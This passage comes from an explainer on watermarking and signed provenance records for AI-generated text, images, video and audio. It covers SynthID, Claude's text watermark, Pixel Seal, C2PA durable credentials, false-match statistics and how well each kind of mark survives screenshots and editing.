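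Aaronson's example in the AXRP interview is a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where a model can vary only the spacing or formatting. Ordinary sentences can also leave little choice. After "The ball rolls down the", GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. Code often leaves little choice because a program usually fails if one symbol is wrong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that adds up a list of numbers, which a person and a model would write in much the same way. Even storing every output wouldn't help much with such text because, as Aaronson pointed out, finding a list of primes in a provider's database doesn't show that the list came from there.

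A page of mathematics or code can still carry some signal, because it usually contains explanations or comments that could be worded in different ways. The eyewitness account gives the model many word choices, but a list of closed stations in line order would give it almost none. When a passage has few choices, the detector needs more text to reach the same confidence.

Watermarks may be harder to detect in text from better models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can make them even more certain. A detection threshold that works for 200-token passages from one model may therefore miss many passages of that length from its successor.

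### Watermarks that nobody can notice without the key

Even if a watermark preserves the odds within one answer, a determined user could find it by sending the same prompt thousands of times and noticing that the first word varies less than it should. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) constructed a watermark that prevents this. Without the secret key, no efficient program can distinguish marked output from the model's ordinary output, even if it chooses each new prompt after seeing the earlier answers. Users can't observe any loss of quality either, because an observable loss would let them tell the two apart.

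The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can calculate easily but cannot feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them, so the assumption is mild by the field's standards. The provider also has to keep the key secret. An undetectable mark is one that outsiders cannot notice, but it may still be easy to remove by rewriting the text.

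SynthID-Text offers the weaker guarantee for single answers. Even that guarantee assumes that the secret numbers are truly random, but the software calculates them from the key and the text. Lattimore cites experimental evidence that this does not affect a model's performance on later tasks.

### What Claude's watermark can show

Gemini was the first large service to mark its text, and Claude followed in 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text and belongs to a line of methods that began with Aaronson's. It adds no hidden characters and contains nothing that identifies the user. The EU's marking rules prompted Anthropic to add the watermark, but it applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists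 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably when a developer changes the temperature or related settings.

A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. This matters when someone might treat the result as proof of cheating. As with any mark, a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since a passage Claude wrote may be too short or too heavily rewritten to test.

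Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that press officers' own drafts could carry an AI signature even if Claude only cleaned up, translated or formatted them. Anthropic says the mark applies only to words that Claude chooses. Claude uses a different scheme from the green-list one, but the green-list formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If Claude changes 20 tokens in a 400-token press release and all 20 happen to be green, the expected total is 210 green tokens, and z is only 1. Light proofreading is therefore unlikely to trigger a detector.

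A translation by Claude, by contrast, carries a full watermark even if a person wrote and checked every sentence of the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. Axios' concern is therefore justified for offices that publish in several languages.

### Does watermarking make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement drew complaints that the watermark would harm Claude's writing. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises the critics' argument, as reported by the news site Euractiv, that a watermark must by definition make text worse because it influences which words the model chooses. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, had made a fuller version of this argument the month before the rules took effect. Goedecke argues that an image can hide a pattern in noise the eye can't see, but a sentence has no such spare capacity,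 so any change to its wording is noticeable and makes it worse. Goedecke also finds Google's mathematical defence of SynthID suspicious, and adds that at a temperature of zero a provider must either leave out the watermark or override the user's setting.

The argument works against green lists, which change the odds. It is much weaker against schemes that preserve those odds, because the unmarked model has no single best text for the watermark to depart from. Even without a watermark, the software would have drawn its words at random and written "steps" a quarter of the time. Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that people found it counterintuitive that the scheme changes how the software uses the probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves.

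Part of the disagreement may come from simplified descriptions. In Goedecke's illustration, SynthID takes the five most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest secret score. That would harm the text, because a word with a 1% chance could win as often as one with a 90% chance. In the real tournament, an unlikely word rarely enters. Goedecke nevertheless expects providers to adopt SynthID, and rates it at least as good as an ordinary method of sampling from the most likely tokens. The objection about a temperature of zero still holds, and Anthropic's warning about its older models is consistent with it.

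Two of the chairs who oversaw the drafting of the EU's transparency code, which sets out how providers can meet the marking rules, rejected the complaint. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at Sheffield, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the code's 200-token threshold takes into account. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at Pisa, and a spokesperson for the European Commission agreed. They were defending rules they had helped to write, but an outside expert had reached a similar conclusion before the dispute began. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study commissioned by the European Commission, found that the available marking methods do not significantly lower text quality.

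Bontcheva's point about short texts applies best to green-list schemes, because a provider that wants a clear signal from 50 tokens has to increase the bonus for green-list tokens. A scheme that preserves the model's word probabilities would not lower the quality of a short text, but it would fail to mark it reliably.

The evidence supports the chairs on the quality of a single answer. Critics have a stronger case on the loss of variety between answers, which Google's researchers measured and which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or side-by-side ratings would not reveal. Anthropic reports that internal tests found no effect on creativity, but gives no figures. Lost variety matters more to a novelist who asks for 20 openings to the same story than to someone who wants one clear email.

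### The case for marking the words

Supporters mainly argue that a watermark stays with the text when it is copied. If someone pastes the eyewitness account from a chat window into a post, any signed record is left behind, but the watermark remains because it is in the words. Even Goedecke, who argues that text watermarks are trivial to remove, rejects signed metadata as a substitute because a chat reply is not a file that can carry a signature.

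Invisible characters can also travel with copied text, but a search-and-replace deletes them. Removing a statistical watermark takes more effort because the wording has to change, though a second AI can do much of this quickly. Unlike a hash, the watermark can still be tested for when a newspaper quotes only half of a long statement. Aaronson added that a detector could, in principle, work out which parts of a long document came from the model.

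Watermarks may also be fairer than classifiers. Dathathri and colleagues note that classifiers can wrongly flag some groups more often, such as people writing in a second language. A watermark detector wrongly flags text when the word choices happen to agree with a secret key, which has little to do with how fluently someone writes. SynthID-Text also performed consistently across languages, while a classifier did poorly on languages it wasn't trained on.

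The supporters' case is weaker on who can check for the watermark. Aaronson complains that Google has been "stingy" with access to its detector, which leaves colleagues who suspect students of cheating without a way to check. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for approved organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and universities, as well as some business customers. If Claude wrote the account of the evacuation, the stranger who found it in her feed would have to ask someone with access to test it.

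## Watermarks in images, video and audio

The picture of the flooded station has far more room for a watermark than the eyewitness account does. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than three million colour values, and software can change most of them slightly without anyone noticing. A provider can add the watermark while generating the picture or use a second program to add it afterwards.

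### Marks built into generation

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with an array of random numbers, called noise, and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. With a common version of this procedure, anyone with the model can run the steps backwards from a finished picture and recover roughly the noise it started from, even without the prompt.

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) hides the mark in that starting noise. The provider takes the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the array as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and replaces the values near the centre with a secret pattern of concentric rings. The model then makes a picture from the marked noise in the usual way. To test a picture, the provider runs the model backwards to recover the noise, takes its Fourier transform and measures how closely the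 centre matches the rings. Noise recovered from an unmarked picture follows a bell curve, so the provider can calculate how often such a picture would match as closely by chance. Rotating a picture rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves the rings unchanged.

The rings make the noise slightly less random, which limits the images the model can generate. They also hold little information. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) reports that Tree-Ring has difficulty distinguishing secret patterns, so a provider can use only a few.

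*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) stores a 256-bit message in the starting noise without changing the noise's distribution. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the open model Stable Diffusion starts from 16,384 random numbers. The software makes 64 copies of the message, which gives one bit for each number, and encrypts them so that the bits look like fair coin flips. It then draws each number from the negative half of the bell curve if its encrypted bit is 0, and from the positive half if it is 1. Nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the result from ordinary noise. The detector recovers the noise, decrypts the bits from the signs and takes the majority among the 64 copies of each bit.

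This guarantee has a gap similar to the one in the text schemes. If the provider encrypts the same message the same way twice, both pictures start from the same 16,384 signs, so one user's pictures become less varied. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) addresses this by also hiding in the noise a 32-bit seed that the detector uses to decrypt the rest.

A third design puts the mark in the image decoder instead of the noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, and the decoder is the network that turns the result into pixels. *The Stable Signature* (2023) describes how to retrain the decoder so that every picture it produces carries the same hidden signature. Stable Diffusion had originally added its mark in a separate step, which users could switch off by disabling a single line of code. Disabling that line does not remove a signature built into the decoder. However, each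 signature needs its own retrained decoder, which *METR* (2024), a paper on marking images with many different messages, describes as unworkable for a service with millions of users. The design suits a provider that wants to mark the copies of a model it gives to a few business customers.

### Marks added to the finished picture

Google adds its SynthID-Image watermark to all its AI-generated images after the model has produced them. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) explain in *SynthID-Image* that building the mark into each model could require a separate detector for every model and version. Detection could also be slow, because running a diffusion model backwards takes much more computing than reading the pixels once. They expect platforms to check pictures far more often than providers mark them, so the computing needed for each check matters a great deal. The drawback is that altering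 a finished picture always reduces its quality somewhat.

Meta's Pixel Seal (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) works in a similar way, and its published description is detailed. One neural network, the encoder, adds a hidden message called the payload, and a second, the decoder, reads it. The payload is a string of 256 zeros and ones.

To mark the flood picture, the software would first shrink a copy to 256 by 256 pixels. The encoder takes this copy and the payload and produces a faint pattern of the same size. The software enlarges the pattern to fit the original picture, weakens it in smooth areas, where people would notice it most, and adds it to the pixels:

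marked picture = original + α × pattern × local weight

The local weight is high along edges and low on a plain wall. The overall strength, α, is 0.2 in the released version. To read the mark, the software shrinks whatever version of the picture it receives and passes it to the decoder, which returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 256 positions. Rounding these numbers gives the payload. The decoder doesn't need the original picture or the prompt.

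The encoder and decoder networks learn the pattern through training, not from an engineer's design, and the training also makes it survive edits. In each round, the encoder marks a picture, the software applies a random edit such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression, and the decoder tries to read the payload from the result. The training program then calculates which small changes to both networks would have reduced the errors, and makes them. This pushes the encoder towards coarser patterns, because compression destroys very fine detail, and spreads each bit across the picture, because a crop can remove a corner. Souček and colleagues ran 600,000 rounds with 256 pictures in each.

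JPEG compression complicates training because it rounds numbers. A tiny change to the marked picture often makes no difference after rounding, so the training program can't calculate which changes would help. Pixel Seal gives the decoder the compressed picture but calculates the corrections as if compression had changed nothing.

A third network, the discriminator, keeps the mark hard to see. It learns to distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones, while the encoder learns to fool it. This conflicts with making the mark readable, since the best way to fool the discriminator is to add no mark. When the team used the discriminator from the beginning, or began with a faint mark, the decoder never did better than guessing. They therefore started training with strong, visible marks and made the marks fainter later.

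This training prepares a watermark for the edits its developers anticipated. Gowal and colleagues criticize earlier work for often overlooking small rotations, mirror flips and some kinds of noise. They add that researchers still poorly understand how well protection against one edit carries over to another.

### How many matching bits are enough

Suppose Meta put the same 256-bit payload into every AI-generated picture and counted a picture as marked if at least 192 of the bits (75%) matched. The decoder also returns 256 bits for an unmarked picture, and some will match by chance. If each bit is equally likely to match or not, the number of matches behaves like the number of heads in 256 coin flips. The average is 128 and the standard deviation is √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 8, so 192 is eight standard deviations above the average. The exact probability that an unmarked picture has 192 or more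 matches is about 1 in 4 quadrillion.

Shorter payloads give much weaker evidence at the same percentage of matching bits. TrustMark, an open system from Adobe that also marks finished images, has a 100-bit payload, and some systems use only 32 bits.

| Payload (bits) | Matches needed | Average by chance | Standard deviation | Chance that an unmarked picture passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24 | 16 | 2.8 | 1 in 286 |
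| 100 | 75 | 50 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 256 | 192 | 128 | 8 | 1 in 4 quadrillion |

The calculation assumes that the bits from an unmarked picture are fair and independent. Gowal and colleagues point out that they usually aren't. Several bits may respond to the same texture, for example. If the 256 bits always moved together in groups of four, they would amount to only 64 coin flips, and the chance of a false match would rise to about 1 in 26,000. A platform that checked a million unmarked pictures would then wrongly flag about 39.

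SynthID-Image avoids the assumption by running the detector on a collection of unmarked pictures and recording their scores. For a new picture, Google counts how many unmarked pictures scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by the size of the collection plus one. If none of 9,999 unmarked pictures scored as high, the result is 1 in 10,000. To support a figure of one in a million, Google would need at least 999,999 unmarked pictures that resemble the ones people submit. Google can also run the same test against marked pictures, and the detector can return an inconclusive result when the evidence is unclear.

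Souček and colleagues see it as an advantage that the coin-flip formula doesn't need this kind of calibration. The formula certainly takes less work, but the measured rate is better to rely on, because checking the formula's figure would take four quadrillion pictures, which nobody has.

### Payload, visibility and persistence

Longer payloads reduce the chance of an accidental match, but they are harder to hide. With Gaussian Shading, the 16,384 starting numbers can hold 64 copies of a 256-bit message but only 16 copies of a 1,024-bit one, which leaves fewer copies for correcting errors. An encoder that marks finished pictures has the same problem, because it can change the pixels only so much before people notice. Adding bits therefore makes each one weaker unless the whole mark becomes more visible.

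Souček and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by training versions of Pixel Seal with the same payload but different strengths. They scored visibility on a scale where 1 means that 75% of observers would notice a difference from the original. The strongest version scored 0.56, and the decoder still read 96% of its bits correctly after a combination of cropping, compression and a brightness change. The faintest scored 0.30, and the decoder read 86% correctly. Two versions of TrustMark differed more in visibility, scoring 0.19 and 1.66. Most people would notice the second, but the decoder read more of its bits correctly after nearly every kind of edit.

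How well a watermark can be hidden also depends on the image. A photo of dark water and wet tiles can hide a lot, but a drainage diagram in black lines on white would show even a faint pattern. Gowal and colleagues list logos, pixel art, slow gradients and black-and-white images among the difficult cases, and say a provider can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for the Gemini app, includes "not enough details to watermark" and AI edits too small to carry a mark among its reasons for an unclear result.

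### Marking content as AI or identifying its source

Using the same payload in every picture marks the pictures only as AI-generated, but giving each user a different payload lets the provider identify an account. In the method Yang and colleagues describe, the provider traces a picture by comparing the payload it recovers with every entry in a database.

Comparing a picture's payload with every user's increases the risk of a false match. Suppose a provider has a million users with random 100-bit payloads and accepts a 75% match with any of them. Each comparison has only a 1 in 3.5 million chance of producing a false match, but with a million comparisons per picture, about a quarter of unmarked pictures would match at least one user. With 256-bit payloads, the chance is about 1 in 4 billion per picture, if the bits read from unmarked pictures behave like coin flips. A provider with short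 payloads therefore needs a much stricter threshold for naming a user than for reporting that a picture is AI-generated.

Reading an identifier exactly is harder than detecting a mark. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, has a 136-bit payload. If a decoder read each bit correctly 99% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get the whole payload right only about 25% of the time. Adding repetition helps, but leaves fewer bits for the identifier itself. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), SynthID calculates a separate score for whether a mark is present, so a picture can count as marked even when the payload is too damaged to read. When several companies use the same watermark, the payload is still needed to tell their output apart.

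### Video and sound

Pixel Seal watermarks every frame of a video. Running the encoder separately on each frame would be slow, so it shares part of the calculation between neighbouring frames, which usually show nearly the same scene. Marking only every fourth frame would also be faster, but the video could flicker, and the detector would have to search for the marked frames. Pixel Seal needs no extra training on video, but its decoder recovers fewer bits after video compression than after JPEG compression.

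SynthID marks audio by slightly changing the frequencies that make up the sound. Gowal and colleagues note that a provider can mark audio or video while the model is still generating the rest of it, whereas an image has to be finished first. Google marks a video's soundtrack separately from its frames, so a check might find a mark in the sound between the tenth and twentieth seconds but none in the picture, as one would expect if someone had added an AI voice to real footage.

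### SynthID's reach

Since launching SynthID in 2023, Google has added the watermark to over 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, according to company figures reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). The totals on 19 May 2026 were 100 billion and 60,000 years, so the count of images and videos grew by roughly 570 million a day over the following 141 days. People make just over a million checks a day through Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, so they check only a tiny fraction of marked content.

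Older totals are harder to compare because their units may differ. Google reported over 10 billion pieces of content in May 2025, but Gowal and colleagues describe their total of ten billion as images and video frames, and a ten-second clip can contain 240 frames.

The public detector opened on 7 October 2026, when Kohli (2026) announced it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Google had first offered it to journalists, media professionals and researchers in May 2025. It accepts images, video and audio. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao as companies whose marks the detector can find, with Apple to follow. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was among the adopters Google named in May but is not on this list. The stranger with the flood picture can now test it for these companies' marks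 herself, but she can't check the eyewitness account because the detector doesn't accept text.

She will need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google confirmed there is no other way to sign in. The site is still more useful than earlier company tools, because the Gemini app detects only Google's marks and OpenAI's checking page detects only OpenAI's.

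With a public detector, someone could also alter a marked picture repeatedly until the detector stopped reporting a mark, a risk that Hartung and Kutter warned about. Google limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk checking, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. These limits slow such an attack but can't rule it out.

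### When the detector finds nothing

The portal describes itself as "not a general AI detector", and its FAQ correctly states that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI, partly because heavy editing can damage the mark. Google's help page for the Gemini app is less accurate. It states that if the app finds no mark, Google AI didn't create or edit the image, though it notes further down that detection can fail after many alterations.

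The detector cannot identify many AI-generated pictures. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and has a separate public checker for it, according to the European Broadcasting Union. Pictures that OpenAI's models made before the company adopted watermarking have no watermark. A thorough check would require several detectors and would still miss pictures from generators that add no watermark.

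A negative result is more informative when participating companies make a larger share of AI-generated content. Suppose that half of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and the detector is always right about whether a picture has a watermark. If participating companies made 60% of the AI-generated pictures, the detector finds 300, and 200 of the remaining 700 are AI-generated. A negative result then lowers the probability that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to 29%. If participating companies made only 20%, the probability falls to 44%.

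The second case is probably more realistic for pictures meant to deceive, because someone who knows about the detector can choose a generator it doesn't cover.

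## The case for combining the two, and the case against relying on either

A provider can both sign and watermark the flood picture. Supporters of this layered approach want the manifest to supply the detail and the watermark to survive the uploads and screenshots that remove the manifest. A watermark alone has little room for detail. Pixel Seal's 256 bits, for example, would hold only about 32 letters.

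OpenAI began combining the two methods for images on 19 May 2026. Pictures from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface now carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as the Content Credentials that OpenAI began adding in 2024 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). In June the company backed the EU's transparency code, which calls for two layers of marking, and on 31 July it extended SynthID to audio. OpenAI concedes in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that metadata can be removed, that watermarks can degrade, and that labels help only where people see them.

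### What a second layer adds

Suppose 1,000 copies of marked pictures circulate online, the manifest survives in 200 and the watermark in 900, and losing one mark doesn't change the chance of losing the other. These invented numbers illustrate what each arrangement gives a viewer. In the last row, the watermark also contains an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the manifest.

| Marks | Full record | Only a sign of AI | Nothing |
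|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest only | 200 | 0 | 800 |
| Watermark only | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Both, unconnected | 200 | 720 | 80 |
| Both, with the watermark leading to a stored manifest | 920 | 0 | 80 |

Adding a manifest to a watermark barely changes how many pictures a viewer can identify as AI-generated. The manifest's main benefit is the detail it records, such as the edit history, and most viewers see that detail only if the watermark can be used to look up the manifest. OpenAI's announcement describes two separate marks and mentions no such lookup. If a platform discards the manifest, a check can still find OpenAI's watermark but not the edit history.

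Suppose the flood really happened, and someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of it uses an AI tool to make a trivial change. The tool correctly adds a watermark, and a detector that reads only the watermark labels the photograph AI-generated. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), calls this a reversal attack. A manifest can defeat it by showing which part of the picture changed, along with a thumbnail of the original.

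### How a durable credential works

C2PA calls watermarks and fingerprints "soft bindings" when they help people recover a manifest. A manifest backed up this way is a durable credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how to make one.

The provider first watermarks the picture with a short identifier and an indication of where the manifest will be stored. Watermarking has to come before signing because it changes the pixels, which would invalidate a hash computed earlier. The software then computes a fingerprint, a short number based on how the picture looks. A simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. Recompressing the picture changes few of these 64 bits, if any. The software adds the identifier and the fingerprint to the manifest, signs the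 manifest, embeds it in the file and stores a copy in an online repository.

Now suppose the stranger has only a screenshot of the picture. Her checking tool reads the identifier from the watermark and requests the matching manifest from the repository. It then computes a fingerprint of the screenshot and compares it with the one in the manifest. If the two fingerprints are close enough, the tool checks the signature and shows her the record. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, all this takes a few milliseconds. Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* documents one such service, which looks up a manifest using the identifier in a TrustMark watermark.

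The same lookup can expose a replaced manifest. C2PA gives the example of a citizen journalist who films civil unrest and signs the video. Years later, someone else replaces the manifest and presents the video as footage of recent events. The new manifest may be valid, but a news producer who searches the repository finds the older one, with its earlier timestamp. The lookup could also expose a ten-year-old flood photograph, if someone had registered it at the time.

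### When the lookup fails

C2PA considers a single central repository unlikely and expects groups such as news broadcasters to run their own. A checking tool therefore has to query the right repository, which must be online and still hold the manifest. Otherwise, the tool has an identifier but no manifest, a result Young and colleagues class as indeterminate.

When a picture has lost its manifest, how much a viewer can still learn depends on the watermark. A SynthID watermark is evidence of AI. A watermark used only to find the manifest may not indicate whether AI was involved, because photographers can add one too. C2PA's first example of recovering a lost manifest uses a photojournalist's picture.

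The lookup can also return the wrong manifest if someone has copied a watermark from one picture to another, or if the detector misreads a few bits of the identifier. Comparing fingerprints catches the mistake if the two pictures look different, but C2PA makes this comparison optional.

If the picture has no readable watermark, the tool can search by fingerprint alone. This is less reliable, because different pictures can have the same fingerprint, by accident or because an attacker made them match. Two photographs of the same platform taken a second apart might also match. C2PA's lookup service can return several candidates, and C2PA recommends that a person compare them with the picture. C2PA also forbids using a soft binding as a substitute for the hash in a manifest.

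### How much confidence the combination gives

Young and colleagues worked out what a checking tool could find if a provider used a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed the provider generated and signed the content in a secure data centre. The manifest check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. They list 60 combinations that could occur, 20 of which give high confidence.

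All 20 combinations fall into one of two situations. In one, the embedded manifest is valid and its hash matches the file. In the other, the manifest is missing from the file, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. The count doesn't measure how often each combination occurs. According to the study, most files will probably have no recoverable record until C2PA is more widespread.

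This standard rules out the stranger's screenshot, because a screenshot never has the same bytes as the original. Screenshots are one of the main reasons for durable credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts a matching fingerprint as sufficient, but Young and colleagues treat such a match as low confidence. They suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and that companies give forensic investigators access to the rest.

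They worry that a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. If someone altered the station's name on a sign, an 8 by 8 fingerprint would probably stay the same. The stranger would then see a provider's valid record beside a picture that the provider's model never produced.

Hiding the record seems too cautious in this case. The record is good evidence that the picture came from the provider's model, which may be all the stranger wants to know, but weak evidence that nobody has changed it since. A tool could show the record beside the stored thumbnail and warn that her copy differs from the signed file. Young and colleagues allow this if the tool clearly separates such results from high-confidence ones.

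Even the high-confidence results depend on the signer's security. The study defines these results as claims that a tool can validate "with certainty" under specified conditions. Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* makes a weaker claim, that linking C2PA to a watermark can bring "relatively high confidence".

### When the marks contradict each other

A signed manifest and a watermark on the same picture can contradict each other. A valid manifest might describe only editing by a person while the pixels contain an AI watermark. Both marks pass their own tests because each is checked without reading the other.

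Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested a check that compares an image's signed provenance with its watermark. They generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and made seven versions of each, for 3,500 test images in all. The watermark was Pixel Seal, and the detector reported a watermark if at least 75% of the bits matched.

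| Manifest | AI watermark | What the joint check concludes | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not found | No evidence either way | 500 |
| None | Found | AI, with no history | 500 |
| Valid | Not found | The manifest is the only evidence | 0 |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The marks agree | 500 |
| Valid, silent about AI | Found | The marks contradict each other | 2,000 |

The 2,000 contradictory images included 1,500 that the team had compressed, slightly cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 images correctly.

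The team also submitted the same watermarked picture to the public Content Credentials checking site three times. Without a manifest, the site reported no credentials. With an honest manifest, it identified the picture as AI-generated. With a manifest that didn't mention AI, it showed the picture as edited by a person. The site did warn that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had signed with their own certificate. They expect a certificate from a recognised issuer would remove the warning, but they didn't test one.

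The 100% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the marked and unmarked images were easy to tell apart. An average of 50.2% of the bits matched in unmarked images, while at least 90.2% matched in every marked image, even after editing. Almost any threshold between those figures would have worked. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker watermark might not survive the same edits. The joint check would then have only the misleading manifest to go on and would find no contradiction.

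They also did not test any pictures that had a valid manifest but no watermark, as an ordinary signed photograph would. A false alarm on such a picture would cast doubt on an honest photographer. The detector found no watermark in any of the 500 unmarked pictures, but with a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. Those pictures also came from an AI model, and the detector might perform differently on photographs.

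C2PA's guidance says that a manifest for newly created content has to state its source type, so Nemecek and colleagues' claim that the specification doesn't require signers to disclose AI is too broad. The gap is in later editing, because an editing program doesn't have to check for an existing watermark before it signs. The researchers suggest that C2PA could require this check.

They call a picture with contradictory marks an "authenticated fake", but the contradiction doesn't show that anyone lied. If a platform had discarded the original manifest, an honest picture editor could sign the flood picture without knowing that AI made it. A contradiction is still a good reason to investigate, and the manifest's history is probably incomplete.

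In March 2026, Nemecek and colleagues knew of no deployed system that compared the two marks. OpenAI's verification page, launched in May, looks for both marks in images from its own tools, so it already collects the evidence needed to compare them. OpenAI did not mention a warning for cases where the marks contradict each other when it announced the page.

### The case against relying on either

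Layering doesn't help when a deceiver uses a model that adds no marks. Every copy then falls in the "nothing" column of the first table, however many layers other providers use. Young and colleagues favour layering, but they write that malicious content from open-source models won't carry these marks. They also expect sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, to be able to remove or undermine all three methods.

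Because an absent mark proves nothing, OpenAI's checking page draws no firm conclusion when it finds neither a signed record nor a watermark. But some people may assume that an unmarked picture is genuine, while others may distrust genuine pictures that lack a record. Young and colleagues warn about the second mistake, using the example of people who film human rights abuses without access to signing tools. Both mistakes become more tempting as adoption grows, so the problem could get worse even if marking succeeds.

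Some harms also depend little on whether people know that content is synthetic. A sexual image made without someone's consent can humiliate them even if every viewer knows that AI made it. Young and colleagues considered 14 kinds of risk, including phishing, blackmail and harassment, and expected each method to do little to reduce the harm from some of them.

Another objection is that marking may become what Nemecek and colleagues call symbolic compliance. They cite an earlier paper, co-written by two of them, which argued that watermarking without independent verification isn't effective oversight. A provider could technically satisfy a rule with a mark that few tools read or that disappears after one screenshot. This objection applies more to weak enforcement than to the technology. An outside auditor could test for the problem by generating 1,000 pictures, sharing them in ordinary ways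 and counting how many marks remain. Such an audit is possible on a small scale with public detectors, but it requires the provider's cooperation if the detector is private.

Fábrega and colleagues argue that no technical method, present or future, will be enough to stop malicious AI content. They suggest also teaching people that a video is not foolproof evidence of what it shows.

People who reject both marks still need some way to judge the flood picture, and the obvious substitute is a classifier. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own classifiers could be about 95% accurate on output from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, but they report much worse results for off-the-shelf tools. Even a classifier that was 95% accurate on both AI-generated and genuine pictures would make many mistakes. In a feed of 1,000 pictures of which 100 are AI-generated, it would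 flag 95 AI-generated pictures and 45 genuine ones, so almost a third of the pictures it flagged would be genuine.

Young and colleagues also point out that the better a classifier gets, the more people trust it, and the more damage its remaining mistakes do. They recommend classifiers mainly for forensic experts who know how the tools fail. For everyone else, the alternative to relying on either mark is mostly ordinary reporting, such as calling the station's operator or looking for other witnesses. This often works better than any technical check, but nobody can do it for every picture in a feed.

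### The reply about large providers

Supporters can reply that most AI content comes from a few large providers, so marks from those companies would cover most of what people see. Google marks about 570 million images and videos a day, which makes this plausible. But that total leaves out what people make with unmarked models on their own computers, so it doesn't show what share of all AI content carries a mark.

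High overall coverage could also hide low coverage of the content that matters most. Suppose people share 1,000 AI-generated pictures, 20 of them to deceive. If 95% of the 980 harmless pictures have marks but only 5 of the 20 deceptive ones do, overall coverage is still about 94%.

The reply is stronger for content that becomes misleading only after someone else shares it. In one of C2PA's examples, an illustrator working on a novel uses AI to show a flood destroying a famous monument, and someone else posts a screenshot of the image as news. The illustrator had no reason to avoid a model that adds marks, and the person who posted the screenshot may not know about the watermark. Young and colleagues likewise expect manifest recovery to help investigators mainly when the adversary is unsophisticated.

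## Which mark survives copying, editing and deliberate removal

Most people who share the flood picture aren't trying to hide where it came from, but they may remove a mark by accident when they take a screenshot, upload the picture again or crop out a stranger's face. A few people want to remove the mark. Signed manifests, image watermarks and text watermarks differ greatly in how well they survive ordinary handling, heavy editing and deliberate removal.

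### Screenshots, uploads and pasted text

Copying a file keeps its manifest. An image emailed as an attachment or moved to a memory stick has the same bytes, so the hard binding still matches. When software makes a new file from the image, the manifest may be lost or the binding may no longer match.

A screenshot never includes the original image's signed manifest, because the phone saves the colours on its screen as a new image without reading the original file.

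Uploading a picture often removes or invalidates its manifest too. To save space, a website typically decodes the picture into pixels, shrinks it and compresses it again. The program that writes the new file copies only the metadata its developers told it to copy. Even if it copies the manifest, the hash no longer matches because the image data has changed. The viewer then sees an error and may suspect tampering, although the server only resized the picture. Converting a JPEG to PNG or WebP makes the manifest harder to preserve, because each format stores it in a different place. OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ways metadata can disappear or break. A website can prevent the loss by signing a new manifest that lists the old one as an ingredient, but platforms vary in whether they do this.

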